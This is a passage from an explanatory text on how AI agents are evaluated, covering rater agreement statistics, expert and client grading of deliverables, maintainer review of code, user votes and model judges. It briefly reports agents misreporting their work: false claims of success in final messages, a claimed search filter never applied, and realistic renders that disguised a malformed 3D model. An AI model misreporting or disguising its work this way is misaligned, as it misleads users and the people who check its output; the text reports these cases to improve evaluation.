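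$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters judge 100 runs. They both pass 20 and both fail 70, and the ten disagreements split evenly.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Rater A fails | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 90 runs, so $p_o = 0.90$. Each rater passes 25% of the runs. Two people who passed 25% at random would both pass a run $0.25 \times 0.25 = 6.25\%$ of the time and both fail it $0.75 \times 0.75 = 56.25\%$ of the time, so $p_e = 0.625$. Kappa is therefore:

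$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.73$$

The raters achieved 73% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. If they had both passed only two runs and both failed 88, with the same ten disagreements, they would still have agreed on 90% of runs, but kappa would have been 0.23. This difference matters most for rare events such as side effects, where two raters could agree on nearly every run but hardly ever flag the same one.

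Two raters can have a high kappa and both be wrong, for example if both overlook the newsletter subscription in the Lisbon run. To measure accuracy, researchers can include some runs with known faults and count how many each rater finds.

### How far raters agree

| Study | What two raters or groups judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | Success on live websites | 95.9% | About 0.90 (estimate) |
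| Lù and colleagues | Success of one agent on WebArena | 89.3% | About 0.78 (estimate) |
| Wang and colleagues | Four labels for each step | | 0.847 to 0.987 |
| Dong and colleagues | Whether a recorded failure was correct | 85.6% | 0.59 |

The two estimates assume that each rater passed a share of runs close to the published success rate, and that the 95.9% refers to verdicts on Operator's runs. The 89.3% comes from a second labelling of the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, which are a small part of the collection's 1,302 runs. Experts may have agreed more or less often about other agents and websites.

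OSWorld-Pro measured agreement between each annotator and a reviewer who had not yet seen the annotator's labels. Kappa was 0.987 for which subgoal the agent was working on, 0.940 for whether the step completed it, 0.869 for whether the step made progress and 0.847 for whether the subgoal was feasible. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last two are more subjective. If the agent can't find a menu option, the option may not exist or may be in an unopened submenu. If the agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, one rater may see progress and another may not.

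The detailed instructions also help raters agree by settling some answers in advance. Raters can assign an agent's step only to the same subgoal as the previous step or to the next one in order, and they don't count rechecking confirmed work as progress. Settling answers this way is an advantage if the rules are sensible.

Small disagreements also add up over a long task. Annotators and reviewers agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal. Tasks averaged 9.2 subgoals, so if disagreements were independent, the two raters would agree on every subgoal in only about 66% of tasks ($0.956^{9.2} \approx 0.66$). Disagreements probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the true share is likely higher. Partial scores are more stable, differing between the two raters by about four percentage points per task on average.

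The 0.59 in the audit by Dong and colleagues comes from a much harder test. Of the 104 runs that both human groups reviewed, 74 were included because two model judges had disagreed about the verdict or the cause. The researchers warn that this is a stress test, not an estimate of agreement on ordinary runs. The groups disagreed on 15 of the 104. Even if they had agreed on all the other 46 runs in the audit, their overall agreement would have been 90%.

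The people in the audit also had a harder question to answer. They had to decide whether the agent had failed, the script had rejected a success, the task was broken or the evidence was insufficient, while an OSWorld-Pro annotator decided whether one click had advanced one subgoal. Most of the audited runs were real failures, so the groups would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, which lowers kappa for the same level of raw agreement. The two results therefore don't show that one study had better raters.

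### Labour and qualifications

Detailed labels take a long time to produce. OSWorld-Pro took over 5,000 person-hours for 305 tasks, including the reviewers' independent labels and any rework. That averages at least 16 hours per task, or nearly 18 minutes for every step in the recorded runs. An annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on each task.

A pass-or-fail verdict takes much less work, but the number of verdicts grows quickly. Testing six agents on 300 tasks with two raters per run requires 3,600 verdicts, or 600 hours at ten minutes each, before anyone resolves a disagreement. A team with less time could have one person label every run and a second label a random sample. This would show how often the raters disagree but leave most mistakes uncorrected.

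The right qualifications depend on what raters have to recognise. The six experts who worked with Lù and colleagues knew the websites and tasks from their own research on web agents. Wang and colleagues gave tasks that involved programming to annotators with technical training. OSWorld-Pro used 25 annotators and reviewers from five countries, supplied by a contractor. The annotators needed a degree and at least six months' experience of labelling computer-use agents. They also had to pass tests of English and Linux and label two sample tasks correctly. A degree doesn't show that someone will notice an error such as a calendar entry on the wrong day, so the sample tasks, which test the work itself, are probably the most useful part of this screening.

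### Fatigue, explanations and agents' names

The high agreement in these studies doesn't rule out influences that affect all raters in the same way. Few experiments have studied people who rate agents, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Fatigue is likely to affect the hardest runs most. Xue and colleagues found that Operator, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.7 took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots. A tired rater may skim these runs and miss the step that decides the verdict. Researchers can limit session length, shuffle the runs and repeat a few later to see whether a rater's standards have changed. The OSWorld-Pro team checked for suspicious repetition and labelling times to catch annotators who broke its ban on language models. The same checks could reveal raters who had stopped reading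 carefully.

An agent's explanation can also sway raters. In the MT-Bench study of chat answers, raters who disagreed with GPT-4's verdicts were willing to change about a third of those votes after seeing its reasoning. Raters of agents often see the agent's reasoning at every step, as they did in the studies by Lù and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. Removing the reasoning would make it harder to tell why an agent failed, but raters can record a verdict before they read it. If the user asked a question, they still need the agent's answer from the start. Researchers could measure the influence of explanations by showing them to half of the raters and comparing how many failed runs each half passed.

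Neutral labels may not stop raters from favouring an agent they admire or have helped to build. Xue and colleagues note that Operator doesn't provide its intermediate thoughts and SeeAct doesn't return a final response, so an experienced rater could recognise either agent from the format of its record. Showing only actions and screenshots, in the same layout for every agent, would remove some of these clues. In a study of a single agent, such as the Operator test by Akkil and colleagues, raters will know which agent they are judging, so choosing raters with no stake in the result is a better safeguard.

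The way researchers assign runs to raters can bias a comparison between agents, even when no rater favours one of them. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two groups reviewed the same 104 runs, and one judged 20.2% of the benchmark verdicts wrong while the other judged 13.5% wrong. If each group had rated a different agent instead, two equally good agents could have appeared almost seven percentage points apart. Each rater should therefore judge runs by every agent in the comparison.

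## Expert and user judgment of finished work

A rater can check a hotel booking against the user's requirements, but a report, a logo or a code change may meet every written requirement and still fail because a client, colleague or user doesn't accept it. For such tasks, researchers ask professionals or users to judge the finished work as a whole. As in preference rating of chat answers, the judges often see only what the agent delivered, but this may be a set of spreadsheets or a 3D model that takes an hour to inspect.

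### Comparison with a professional's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The OpenAI researchers started with the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy and chose well-paid occupations within them in which most of the work is digital. They hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished version by a professional. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, summarised in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote that complies with World Health Organization standards.

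The graders work in the same occupation as the task's author. They see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled versions of the work, then rank the versions and explain their choice. Patwardhan and colleagues graded 220 of the tasks this way. They ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took roughly 2,000 or more hours of expert time.

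In the original study, graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better, the highest share of any model. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties, so the gap between the two models is 3 percentage points if ties count as successes and 10 if only wins count.

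The 74% score is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied, not the share of work in these occupations that it can do. With 14% ties, two equally good professionals would each win 43% of comparisons and so score 57%. The tasks are also unusually clear, with all the necessary context in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

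Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. The researchers gave a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts, who rated nearly half of them acceptable but weaker than the professional's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with about 3% "catastrophic", a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, the second expert judged GPT-5's version better.

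That last figure is a sign of how much experts disagree. To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a value $H$ of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work:

$$\text{agreement} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |H_1 - H_2|\,\big]$$

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on this measure, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. Chance could account for much of both figures. If 40% of verdicts favoured the model, 50% favoured the professional and 10% were ties, two people guessing at those rates would score 51%. On that assumption, the experts were about two fifths of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

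Checking finished work also takes time from whoever uses it. Suppose an expert gets a deliverable from a model, reviews it, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. If the model takes time $M$, the review takes $R$, the expert's own work takes $H_T$ and the model's version is good enough with probability $w$, the expected time is:

$$M + R + (1 - w)\,H_T$$

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task ($H_T$) and 109 minutes to review a model's output ($R$). GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and won 39% of comparisons, so the expected time with the model is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. A model that wins less than about 28% of the time adds to the expert's total time, and GPT-4o won only 12.5%. The calculation understates the models' usefulness by assuming that the expert redoes work that was acceptable but weaker. It also leaves out the harm from serious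 mistakes that the expert misses, which makes the models look more useful than they are.

### Acceptance by a client

A client usually receives one version of the work and has to decide whether to accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this decision, with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and audio production. Most are real jobs that freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork had already completed. The freelancers took 28.9 hours per project on average (median 11.5), and the average project cost about $630.

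Each rater reads the client's brief, studies the freelancer's deliverable and then compares the agent's with it. The rater chooses one of three verdicts:

- The agent's work is worse than the freelancer's, to the point that a reasonable client would not accept it.
- It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- It also exceeds the freelancer's work in overall quality.

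Three raters judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict. Raters must judge as a reasonable client would, which limits the influence of their own tastes, and they hold the agent's and the freelancer's work to the same standard. For example, they don't mark the agent down for omitting a minor component that the freelancer also omitted.

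None of the three verdicts covers a deliverable that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but still good enough for the client, like nearly half of GPT-5's losing work in GDPval. Raters have to decide for themselves how to classify such work.

The raters agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could recognise acceptable work. The best agent in the original study completed only 2.5% of projects, and two raters who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every success by hand, and they re-evaluated 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the raters had wrongly failed. But with a sample of 50, the raters could still have wrongly failed up to 5.8% of projects, and the best agent's true score could have been as high as 8%.

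Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives human-judged results for three newer models.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best in the original study) | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Some of this increase may come from a better setup. The original computer-use agents had an hour per session by default, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable and sent it back for revision. Even so, Claude Fable 5's score means that raters would have accepted about 38 of the 240 projects.

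In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of longer projects with visual or audio output, where models are weaker. Because the tasks differ, the gap doesn't show that clients are stricter than professional graders.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

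The maintainers of an open-source software project decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a pull request, into the main version. They look at the whole change, including parts that unit tests don't cover.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human judgment of finished work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. For each task, the researchers picked one of the agent's runs at random and judged whether a maintainer could merge the change without substantial extra work. They checked for missing or incorrect core functions, inadequate tests, missing or incorrect documentation, formatting errors, and other problems with code quality. The early-2025 agents often wrote working code that was hard to use without changes.

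With 18 tasks, the study can't show how common the problem is. A commenter in the forum discussion *METR Research Update* also wanted the study repeated with another model, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted when it wrote code.

In a larger study in 2026, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests* puts that share between half and two thirds for individual models. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*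 reports that the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

Maintainers can also reject good changes, so the researchers included human-written changes as a baseline to help show how much of the rejection rate came from strict or inconsistent reviewers. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of the agents' changes, a simple adjustment would divide the second figure by the first and give the agents a rate of 50%. METR's estimate of roughly half already includes an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing.

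The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem. The last two are errors that the tests missed, so better tests could catch some of them. Poor quality is harder to test for. A change may work today but be so hard to read that the next developer who edits it introduces a fault, which maintainers then have to deal with.

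METR warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a review. Better instructions could probably fix many of the faults. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study doesn't show how often maintainers would reject work by current models.

### Research judged by the original authors

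Someone who has already worked on a research question may be best placed to spot weaknesses in a new result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions and asked the researchers who had done the original work to judge the results. The agents could handle the engineering, but those researchers rejected the results on both questions.

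A script could not have produced this verdict, because correctly run experiments can still lead to conclusions that aren't worth publishing. The original authors know which explanations they have already ruled out and which comparisons a reviewer would demand. They may also prefer their own approach, and a study of two questions can't separate that preference from real faults in the work. Independent reviewers could help separate them if they saw both sets of results without knowing who produced them.

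### Votes from users

Graders and maintainers judge work on behalf of a profession or a project. Users can also judge agents on their own requests, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do with chat answers. In *Computer Agent Arena* (2025), where agents operate virtual computers, and *BrowserArena* (2025), where they browse the live web, a user submits a task, two unnamed agents attempt it, and the user votes for the better one. Voters can see what the agents do as well as the results.

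Users know their own preferences but may be unable to check the work. Someone who asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon may vote between two suggestions before finding out whether either is quiet.

To turn votes into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each agent $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ is:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

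Suppose agent A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit both results exactly, since $9/12 = 3/4 = 75\%$. The model predicts that A would beat C in $9/10 = 90\%$ of votes, even if no user has compared them. With more agents, strengths rarely fit every result, so a program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Published rankings usually convert the strengths into scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1:

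$$R_i = 400 \log_{10} \pi_i + \text{constant}$$

In the example, A leads B by 191 points, so a gap can look large on this scale when the difference in votes is small. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on its own adaptation of GDPval. If the scores follow the usual scale, the judge would prefer Sol's work in about 56% of comparisons. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, the judge was a language model, so the result doesn't update OpenAI's expert grading.

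A single score per agent is also a simplification, because it has to fit all the comparisons at once, including those with other agents. Mazeika and colleagues used the same model to rank agents on the Remote Labor Index, with the human freelancers fixed at 1,000 points. Manus scored 509, which implies that its work should match or beat the freelancer's on about 5.6% of projects, but raters judged that it did so on only 2.5%.

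The winner of a vote may still have failed the task. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by asking raters which deliverable in each pair was closer to being acceptable and which had higher overall quality. Overall quality decided the vote only if both agents had completed the project. They also compared agents with freelancers, a comparison that votes between agents don't provide.

BrowserArena collected feedback on individual steps as well as votes, because a vote doesn't show developers what went wrong. The feedback revealed recurring trouble with CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and direct navigation to web addresses, which developers can then test separately. Step-level feedback could also show that a winning agent got its result in a way the user would have refused, but only if the user reads the steps.

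### What judges catch and what misleads them

The main argument for judging work as a whole is that people notice faults nobody thought to list. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Across roughly 400 evaluations, raters found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or malformed parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. A checklist could easily catch an eight-second video that should have lasted eight minutes, but it would be much harder to write an item that rejects a childlike drawing or robotic voice-over and still accepts every good alternative.

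Judges respond to presentation as well as quality. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions to check each file's layout and correctness, which removed the squares and raised the model's win rate by five percentage points, though some of that gain may have come from more accurate work. Brand and Burnham question whether the graders judge as paying customers would or rely on superficial features. Patwardhan and colleagues count style and format as part of professional quality, and a client would probably agree that black squares make a document worse.

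Presentation can also reveal who did the work, even without labels. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader's opinion of AI could therefore still have affected their judgment.

An attractive deliverable can hide a serious fault. For one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic images of it. The images looked good, but the Center for AI Safety found that the agent had made them with an image generator. The 3D model they were supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who opened only the images might have accepted them. The best defence against this is the raters' training and access to every file, but raters spent an average of 11.4 minutes on projects that took people 28.9 hours. Mazeika and colleagues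 say that current agents' faults are often obvious enough for such short evaluations to work, and expect evaluations to take longer as the agents' work improves.

Disagreement between experts is easier to manage, because researchers can collect more verdicts. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, raters who compared two agents agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, but they chose opposite winners in just 5.9% of cases. Most of their disagreements were about whether to call a tie. Averaging many such verdicts can rank agents fairly reliably even when a single verdict is doubtful, unless most judges share the same bias.

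## Model judges compared with human raters

Even a quick human verdict on a long run takes several minutes, and a benchmark may need thousands of verdicts, so many researchers use model judges instead. Unlike a script, a model judge can accept a correct answer in any wording. Since 2025, several teams have measured how closely model judges agree with human raters, and their results range from barely better than chance to almost perfect agreement.

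### How a model judge works

A model judge receives the task and some record of the run, then returns "success" or "failure". Its designer has to decide how much of the record to include. Autonomous Evaluation, an early judge for web agents, uses the agent's actions but only the last screenshot, so it misses anything that appeared only on earlier pages, such as the cancellation terms next to a room rate. WebVoyager's judge uses every screenshot. That works for short runs, but Operator's runs often exceed 100 screenshots, which is sometimes more than the model can process.

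WebJudge, the judge that Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, tries to keep only the screenshots that matter. It works in three steps:

1. From the task description, a model lists the key points that a successful run must satisfy.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, then gives a verdict.

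For the Lisbon booking, the key points would include the refundable rate. The page where the agent chose the rate should score 5 and a cookie notice 1. The judge would probably miss the newsletter, because no key point covers it.

WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final message, because some agents don't provide one and Xue and colleagues found that the messages often contained false claims. Leaving it out keeps a false report of success from affecting the verdict. But when the user asked a question, the judge can't assess the agent's answer unless it also appears in the list of actions.

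The second step needs a separate request for every screenshot, which makes long runs expensive to judge. Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to do this step, so each run needs only two requests to a larger model.

### WebJudge's agreement with people

Xue and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. They tested each judge with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini.

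| Judge | Screenshots used | Agreement with GPT-4o as the model | Agreement with o4-mini as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Autonomous Evaluation | Last one | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebJudge | Selected | 83.6% | 85.7% |

The figures are averages over six agents, or five for WebVoyager's judge. Agreement rose to 87.0% when WebJudge-7B selected the screenshots. Part of that gain may come from WebJudge-7B's training data, which included runs by three of the six agents. Its agreement averaged 88% on those three and 86% on the others.

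The lower agreement rates in the table are worse than they look, because a judge could get a similar rate by failing every run. Human raters marked 70% of the runs by the agent Browser Use as failures, so such a judge would have agreed with them 70% of the time. WebVoyager's judge, using GPT-4o, agreed with them 71.3% of the time, and AgentTrek, a judge that relies on the agent's written reasoning, agreed 63.3% of the time. WebJudge did much better than this baseline. With o4-mini, its published agreement and success rates imply a Cohen's kappa between about 0.65 and 0.74, depending on the agent.

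Long runs account for much of the difference between the judges. With GPT-4o, Autonomous Evaluation agreed with people on 84.7% of runs by SeeAct but only 71.7% of runs by Operator. On Operator's runs, both simpler judges agreed with people less often as the number of steps grew, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high at 80 steps.

A judge can also estimate a success rate well while getting many individual runs wrong. People passed 184 of Operator's 300 runs and WebJudge with o4-mini passed 175, a difference of three percentage points. But the two disagreed on 49 runs, so WebJudge must have failed 29 that people passed and passed 20 that people failed. A developer who wanted the overall rate could accept this, but one who wanted to know which tasks Operator can do would get the wrong answer for about one task in six.

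### Judges in early 2025

Until then, researchers had often tested model judges against scripted checks. In one such test, which Lù and colleagues cite, the best judge matched WebArena's official checks 80.6% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because those checks miss nearly half of successful runs.

Lù and colleagues compared 12 judges with their experts' labels. Their own judges received the agent's actions and reasoning along with the final page, shown as a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page). The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o and the accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. About three in ten of the runs it passed were failures according to the experts. The official scripts had higher precision but much lower recall, so they tended to underestimate agents' success, while the judges overestimated it.

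WebJudge later reached a precision of 82.0% on the same collection of runs, thanks to both a better method and a better model. With the version of GPT-4o that Lù and colleagues had used, its precision was 73.7%, about four points higher than that of their best judge. Switching to o4-mini added about eight more points.

The gain in precision had a cost, which shows in the success rates on WebArena.

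| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge (Lù and colleagues) | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 14.5% |

WebJudge with o4-mini was so strict that it recognized only about 58% of the successful WebArena runs, an estimate based on its precision and these rates. Across three benchmarks, the success rates it gave agents differed from the experts' by 10.5 percentage points on average, slightly more than the official scripts' 9.8. WebJudge with GPT-4o had lower precision but differed by only 5.9 points, because the failed runs it passed more nearly offset the successful runs it failed.

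The better version therefore depends on the purpose. Someone collecting successful runs to train a new agent wants high precision, since every false positive trains the agent on a failed run. Someone reporting a success rate needs false positives and false negatives to balance, or to know how many there are of each well enough to correct for them.

### What the judges got wrong

Lù and colleagues read through runs that a GPT-4o judge had misjudged and found four common kinds of error.

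A model judge passed an agent that had opened an item in the first row instead of the second. The agent had misread the screen and wrote that it had found the right item. The judge had no screenshot to check this against, so it accepted the claim.

In the second, the judge accepted the WorkArena++ agent's false claim that it had applied a search filter, and listed the filter among the agent's achievements. Lù and colleagues connect this to a tendency that other researchers have found in language models generally to agree with what they read even when it is wrong.

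In the third kind of error, the judge misses a detail in the instruction. For example, one judge passed the agent that had put cereal in the cart without buying it. WebJudge's list of key points should help with these errors, because the judge then has to look separately for evidence of a purchase.

In the last kind, the judge misinterpreted an action. In the Pittsburgh run, the agent ended with the action that reports a task as impossible. The judge had the screenshot and correctly noted that it showed the driving time, but it treated the final action as part of the search and missed that the user would never receive the answer.

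More evidence could have prevented the first two errors, but not the Pittsburgh error, where the judge had all the information it needed. A human rater would be unlikely to make that mistake, though a tired one might make the third.

### Changing what the judge sees

To test how much the evidence matters, Lù and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-4o mini different views of the final page. The judge always received the agent's actions and reasoning too.

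| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Accessibility tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

Removing the page lowered precision by less than four points from the best result. The judge evidently based most of its verdicts on what the agent had written and done, which fits the errors described above. Giving it both views of the page was no better than giving it one, and Lù and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted it.

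GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, and newer judges seem to make more use of images. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots in their audit, fewer than 10% of the judges' verdicts changed, but the judges found about 40% fewer wrongly rejected successes, the cases the audit was looking for.

A judge's errors also depend on how it reads the record. Jang and colleagues compared two judges on phone tasks from iOSWorld. One read the whole run at once, while the other examined each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any single step appeared to meet it. The step-by-step judge wrongly marked 188 criteria as met, while the whole-run judge wrongly marked 79. With up to 50 steps per run, the step-by-step judge had many chances to mistake partial progress for success, and it could not reverse a mark based on a later step.

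### The judge for OSWorld-Pro

OSWorld-Pro has the most detailed comparison so far, because people had labelled every step of the runs. Wang and colleagues first asked a model separately about every subgoal at every step, which took thousands of requests for a long run. They then had a model go through the steps in order, and finally sent the whole run in one request. Such a request can contain hundreds of screenshots and 500 megabytes of data. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests that large, so the researchers have no results for judges from other companies.

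The judges' scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" labels and the F1 for "no" labels. F1 combines precision and recall in one number. A judge can't get a high macro-F1 by always giving the more common answer. The human scores come from comparing each annotator with a reviewer who had labelled the same run independently.

| Label for each step | Best judge (GPT-5.6-Sol) | People |
|---|---|---|
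| Which subgoal the agent was working on | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal was feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge nearly matched people on completion but was far behind on feasibility. People labelled 15.3% of steps as aimed at something impossible, while the judge labelled only 5.1% that way. With reasoning switched off, the same model labelled 9.7% of steps infeasible and scored 67.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes judges overestimate what is possible.

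The completion score slightly overstates how well the judge agrees with people, because it counts a step only if the judge had already labelled progress correctly, which excludes many steps. A second measure, whether the agent completed each subgoal at any point in the run, avoids this problem. On that measure, the judge agreed with people 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% between two people.

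When Wang and colleagues ranked agents, people decided which subgoals were feasible, and the judge decided which of those the agent had completed. This is a sensible use of a judge with an uneven record, but the ranking still depends on whether an agent completed every feasible subgoal in a task. If errors were independent, the judge would match people on every subgoal in only about 57% of tasks ($0.941^{9.2} \approx 0.57$), compared with 66% for two people. The researchers checked agreement on the share of subgoals completed in each task, not on whether the agent completed all of them.

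Judging all 305 tasks with the best model cost about $250, or 82 cents a task. Human labeling took at least 16 hours a task. A smaller model in the same family, GPT-5.6-Terra, agreed with the human labels on 93.9% of subgoals and cost $155.

### Three more judges from 2026

Jang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Mini to judge agents' runs on iOSWorld and compared its judgments with those of human raters on 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The model and the raters agreed on 89% of runs, with a kappa of 0.77. The model made no errors on whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but it was wrong on about 15% of criteria about what the agent had reported. It was too lenient on single-app tasks, where all three of its errors were false positives, and too strict on tasks across several apps, where all five were false negatives.

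The researchers then gave the same runs to five other models. According to the paper's error counts, human raters had passed 52 of the 128 runs (40.6%), although one of its tables gives 35.2%.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
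| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

The full GPT-5.4 was the worst judge, well behind its smaller version. It wrongly passed only one run but wrongly failed 27, more than half of the successful runs. A stronger model may detect more small flaws and fail a run for any one of them, although the study doesn't establish why this happened. A model's general ability is a poor guide to how closely its verdicts match people's, so researchers have to test each judge on the task they will use it for.

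For MM-ToolSandBox, Ma and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, partly because it had the lowest false positive rate of the candidates they compared. It agreed with the majority of three experts on 86 of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.71. It was also too strict, passing 34 runs when the experts passed 44, with two false positives and 12 false negatives.

The two published percentages make the judge look closer to a human expert than it was. The experts' figure, 89.3%, is the agreement between pairs of experts, while the judge was compared with the majority, which is more stable. The pairwise figure implies that the experts split two to one on about 16 runs, so each expert was outvoted on about five on average. The judge disagreed with the majority on 14. An expert has some advantage in this comparison, since the majority includes their own vote.

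Ning and colleagues report the highest agreement, on iPrefBench. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, matched human verdicts on 97.0% of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.94. It also matched people on 95.2% of judgments about whether the agent had obtained a detail it needed from the user, and 93.9% of judgments about whether a question had been necessary.

### Why reported agreement varies so much

Put side by side, these results could suggest that judges are excellent or nearly useless.

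| Study | Runs compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | 100 | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Jang and colleagues | 128 | 89% | 0.77 |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 | 86% | 0.71 |
| Xue and colleagues (WebJudge with o4-mini) | 1,800 | 85.7% | 0.65 to 0.74 (estimate) |
| Dong and colleagues | 104 | | 0.19 to 0.32 |

Chance explains only some of the spread in agreement. With 100 runs, the 95% interval is about 92% to 99% for an agreement of 97%, and about 78% to 91% for an agreement of 86%. These intervals do not overlap, so the two studies at the top and middle of the table probably differ for some other reason.

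The most likely explanation is how much each judge knew. In iPrefBench, the judge had a list of criteria and the invented user's hidden profile, so it only had to check whether the agent reserved the right restaurant for the right number of people. WebJudge had to work out the criteria from the request.

The share of successful runs also affects agreement, as the comparison with a judge that marks every run as a failure showed. Kappa corrects for this imperfectly, so comparing kappas from agents with very different success rates is risky.

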